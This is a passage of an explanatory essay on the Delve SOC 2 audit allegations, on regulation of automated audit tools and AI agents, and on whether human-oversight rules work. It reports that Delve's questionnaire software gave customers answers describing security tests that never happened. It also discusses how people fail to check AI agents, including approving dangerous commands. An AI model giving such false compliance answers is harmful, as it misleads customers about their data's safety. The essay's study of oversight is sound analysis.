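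The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. Some of the leaked draft reports still had blanks for the client's signature, description and network diagram, but according to DeepDelver they already contained the tests, the results and the final opinion. If so, somebody wrote the opinion before the client had described the system.

DeepDelver supported this with a text comparison. The leak contained 575 files, including 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't test the control for security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. Each also stated that the client had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities, and had lost no customer whose data it would need to delete.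 For a control requiring cybersecurity insurance, every report gave a result about security incidents, although an auditor could have tested that control by asking for the policy.

Many companies use the same controls and auditors reuse good descriptions of tests, so shared wording alone isn't suspicious, but identical facts are harder to explain. Suppose each company had a 95% chance of having no significant staffing change during its audit period, which is generous for start-ups. If the companies were independent, the chance that none of the 259 had such a change would be less than one in 500,000. At least some of those statements were therefore almost certainly not the results of tests.

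The text comparison doesn't show who wrote the files or whether auditors ever signed them. Kaushik's December email called them "draft audit reports", and an auditor could in principle have replaced standard text in a draft with real results. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether this happened. The text comparison also can't show that any client's security was poor, because a company with excellent controls could have received the same template.

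### Delve's reply and what has happened since

Delve gave its fullest reply in early April, in Kaushik's *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik wrote that the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken internal data and used it for a smear campaign. He called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and said that templates are standard on every compliance platform. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve also said that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that clients can choose their auditor.

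Kaushik conceded that Delve had grown quickly and fallen "short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered clients free repeat audits and security tests, and halted all automation that interacts with audit work. It also made clearer that its template policies, board minutes and risk assessments were only starting points. None of this is an admission of fabrication, but the halt implies that some of Delve's automation did interact with audit work, and how much it did so is an important question for an investigator.

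The motives and methods of the person who took the data matter for any case against that person, but they don't change the text of the reports, which anyone with the files can compare.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A spreadsheet linking to draft reports was public | Delve confirmed this in December 2025 |
| Hundreds of reports share text and results | DeepDelver's count of the leaked files; Delve attributes the similarity to standard templates |
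| Delve wrote auditors' conclusions | Allegation; Delve says independent auditors are responsible for them |
| Delve supplied fabricated evidence | Allegation; Delve says it supplied templates |
| An attacker posed as a customer and stole data | Delve's allegation; DeepDelver claims to be a genuine client |

Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced moves to rival platforms. These decisions show that the companies no longer wanted to be associated with Delve, but they are not findings on whether the allegations against it are true.

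The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, responded more cautiously. In a notice on its ethics page, it says it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name, and it reports no findings. It promises action against its members if auditors broke professional standards, lacked a licence or had not enrolled in peer review, in which accounting firms check each other's work. It also refers cases to the state boards that license accountants.

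Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* reports on a proposed federal class action against the recruiting company Mercor and two vendors, including Delve. Job applicants and workers accuse them of negligently failing to protect personal information exposed in a March 2026 breach. The suit concerns responsibility for the breach, so a ruling might never address who wrote the audit reports.

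The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance that the AICPA issued in May 2026. An audit firm's work is "nonconforming", meaning it doesn't meet professional standards, if its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients rather than adapted to each one. A firm can therefore fail even if nobody invented evidence and every client had good security. If Delve's auditors signed reports like those in the leak, they would struggle to meet this standard.

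Reviewers who suspect such a problem are now likely to select several reports, often about five, and compare them with each other and with earlier years. This is sensible because a template report can look normal by itself. But enrolled firms are reviewed only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a firm that signs 1,000 reports a year could sign 3,000 between reviews. The AICPA planned to identify upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms from June 2026 and contact the reviewers early, which helps the quality of reviews but doesn't make them more frequent.

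### What a customer can check

Some of DeepDelver's customers seem to have discovered the problem without access to the leak. Many never looked at the report. Others asked for the latest risk assessment and the penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. The company had no penetration test to show and lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. The author admits that the company had also adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and stayed silent when they led to false answers to customers' questions.

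Those answers came from Delve's questionnaire software, which completed about 70% of the questions. Kaushik cites the figure as proof that the AI worked. DeepDelver complains that the software took its answers from the inaccurate policies, so customers received answers describing security tests and backup exercises that had never happened. Both can be right, because the share of questions the software completed doesn't measure how many of its answers were true.

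IANS advises companies to pick five to ten controls at random and confirm that current evidence exists for each. If half the listed controls don't exist, checking five has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% don't exist, checking ten has just a 40% chance. A short check will therefore usually expose wholesale fabrication but can easily miss a single missing control, so the pump manufacturer should also choose a few controls deliberately, starting with those that protect its suppliers' bank details.

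Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests also asking whether the report covers the service the customer uses, when the testing took place, and what has changed since. A report on January to March can't cover a server that the vendor added in May. The report may also leave out a subcontractor that holds the data, and its conclusions may depend on customers doing certain things themselves, such as removing former employees' access. If the manufacturer doesn't do its part, the bank details can be exposed even if the vendor's report is accurate.

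Each party in the chain can blame another. The customer relied on the auditor, the auditor relied on the platform's evidence, the platform says auditors are responsible, and the vendor clicked "accept" on forms that others had prepared. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may bear the legal consequences. A hospital can't excuse the loss of its patients' records by producing its supplier's certificate. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors may also be liable for false promises that others make on their behalf. Contracts can specify who pays, but the manufacturer still needs an employee responsible for deciding whether the vendor's report is good enough.

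### When auditors may rely on automated work

SOC 2 work follows the AICPA's standards, while audits of American public companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025, so auditors are using them for 2026 accounts.

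Under the rules, evidence isn't more trustworthy just because software handled it. Suppose the pump manufacturer gives its auditor a file of delivery confirmations from an outside carrier. Outside evidence is usually more reliable than a company's own records, but this file has passed through the company's systems, where someone could have changed a 90 to a 100. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test either whether the company altered the information or whether the controls that should prevent improper changes work, including those over the computer systems.

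The auditor has to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces itself, such as its list of invoices, or test the controls over them. At Metro Bank, a test of completeness would have had to start from the core system.

The amendments also cover what auditors must do after software flags unusual items. If a program flags 400 of a million payments, the auditor must investigate whether those payments, singly or together, point to an error in the accounts or a weakness in a control. The auditor can't switch to a looser rule just to have fewer payments to investigate. If the auditor uses one analysis for two purposes, such as finding risky payments and proving that the total is right, the analysis must achieve both. A program that ranks payments by how suspicious they look might be good at finding risky ones but provide almost no evidence that the total is right.

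These rules are useful for AI agents because they concern the evidence, not the type of software. But they don't set a maximum miss rate for a tool or the number of known errors to test it on. An auditor could document the source of every record an agent read and still not know how often the agent overlooks a false invoice.

The FRC's 2026 guidance for UK auditors covers AI agents directly. The regulator's 2025 review of how the six largest UK audit firms certify their automated tools found that the firms weren't formally measuring the tools' effect on audit quality.

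The international standards also hold people responsible. Under ISA 220 (Revised), the standard on audit quality management, the partner in charge is responsible for overall quality whichever tools the team uses, and its guidance lists automation bias among the threats to sound judgement. The international ethics code for accountants has since added that accountants must determine whether a technology's output is suitable for their purpose before using it. An agent that is good at finding duplicate invoices may be unsuitable for judging whether a customer will pay its debts, so a firm needs to decide this for each use rather than once per product.

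### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that requires human oversight of AI, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Many systems that monitor business processes fall outside that group. The act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a simple nightly job that matches records.

| Monitor | Likely position under the act |
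|---|---|
| A fixed rule comparing invoices with deliveries | Not AI |
| An AI agent investigating suppliers' invoices | Usually not high-risk |
| AI detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the high-risk category for credit scoring |
| AI evaluating employees' performance or behaviour | High-risk |
| AI deciding whether people keep public benefits | High-risk |
| AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply | High-risk |

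A system listed as high-risk can still be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't pose a significant risk, unless it profiles people. A company can also make its own monitor high-risk by changing how it uses it. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent records which clerk approved each bad payment, and a manager starts using those records to rank the clerks. The agent is now high-risk because it is being used to evaluate employees. By changing the agent's purpose, the manufacturer may also take on the legal duties of the system's provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name.

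Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not prevent it, since warnings and training didn't eliminate the bias in the spacecraft experiments.

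Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, a minimum that would have been of little use in Michigan, where disputes lasted for years.

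The duties in both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the EU's institutions agreed in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the table and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A company that already uses AI to rank its staff therefore has another year before these duties apply, but data-protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

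The EU AI Act's definition of AI leaves an odd gap for systems that follow fixed rules, as Michigan's MiDAS did. If a European agency built the same system, it would probably not count as AI under the act, although an AI system doing the same job would be high-risk. Fixed rules are easier to inspect, which partly justifies the difference. But that helps only if someone inspects them, and a faulty rule does no less harm to the person it accuses because it is simple.

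### Banks and Singapore's framework for agents

American banks have had guidance on the risks of models since 2011, when regulators introduced the idea of "effective challenge". This means a bank should have its models criticised by people who are independent enough to object, competent enough to find the faults, and influential enough to get them fixed. A junior analyst who spots a fault but can't delay a launch doesn't have enough influence, and neither did Metro Bank's junior staff.

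In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced this guidance with a shorter version that emphasises fitting the effort to the risk. They excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered the technology new and quickly changing. A bank's statistical model for detecting money laundering can therefore fall under the guidance while the agent that closes the model's alerts does not. The bank still has to manage the agent's risks under its general duties. Testing the two together would be reasonable, since either can cause the bank to miss money laundering.

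British guidance is more specific about who is accountable. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, in effect since May 2024, banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital should give a named senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. That manager doesn't have to check each model but must make sure there is a working system for checking them.

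In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It covers four areas: limiting an agent's risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Under the framework, companies should restrict an agent's tools and access, require human approval at significant points such as irreversible actions, and check whether that approval still works over time. The last recommendation is the most valuable, because a company could follow the first two and still have people approve most of the dangerous commands, as they did in Anthropic's experiment.

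### Whether oversight rules blame the wrong person

Requiring a person to supervise an AI system can make that person responsible for errors they had little chance of preventing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the supervisor to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice in the kind of flying they suddenly had to do.

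A later case shows who can be held legally responsible. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had a duty to watch the road and the power to brake, and so was not purely a scapegoat. But Uber had assigned one person to monitor a system that rarely needed help, a long, monotonous job that decades of research had shown people do badly.

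Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a broader argument from a survey of 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the software, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may then do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use and letting its developers and the agency that bought it avoid responsibility. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit the justification and evidence to democratic review.

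This is a strong objection to relying on a reviewer as the only safeguard. Michigan had to reverse many findings even when an investigator had handled them. If the law had simply required a person to sign each finding, it would have added signatures and perhaps someone easy to discipline, without necessarily making the findings more accurate.

The objection is weaker against naming a person who answers for the system. If nobody has that role, complaints go from office to office, as they did in Michigan. Software can't refund a claimant, give evidence in court, or weigh the harm and decide to shut itself down for good. Green's proposal also needs people with authority, because an agency can't justify a system or test its oversight unless somebody is responsible for that work. Elish and Green give good reasons to choose someone who controls the budget, the staffing and the decision to use the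 system, rather than the clerk who sees the last screen.

The AI Act partly reflects this. Article 26 requires organisations to give overseers authority and support, and an organisation that breaks these duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a company can still dismiss the clerk, and it could claim to provide "authority and support" by adding only a line to a job description.

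A planted-error test is a fairer way to assign blame. Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer approves an agent's false finding and the company loses $50,000. The company can mix similar false findings into the ordinary work of other clerks with the same training, records and time. If those clerks catch nine in ten, it is reasonable to ask what this clerk did differently. If they catch one in seven, the fault is mainly in how the company organised the review, and the finance director who approved it should answer for the loss.
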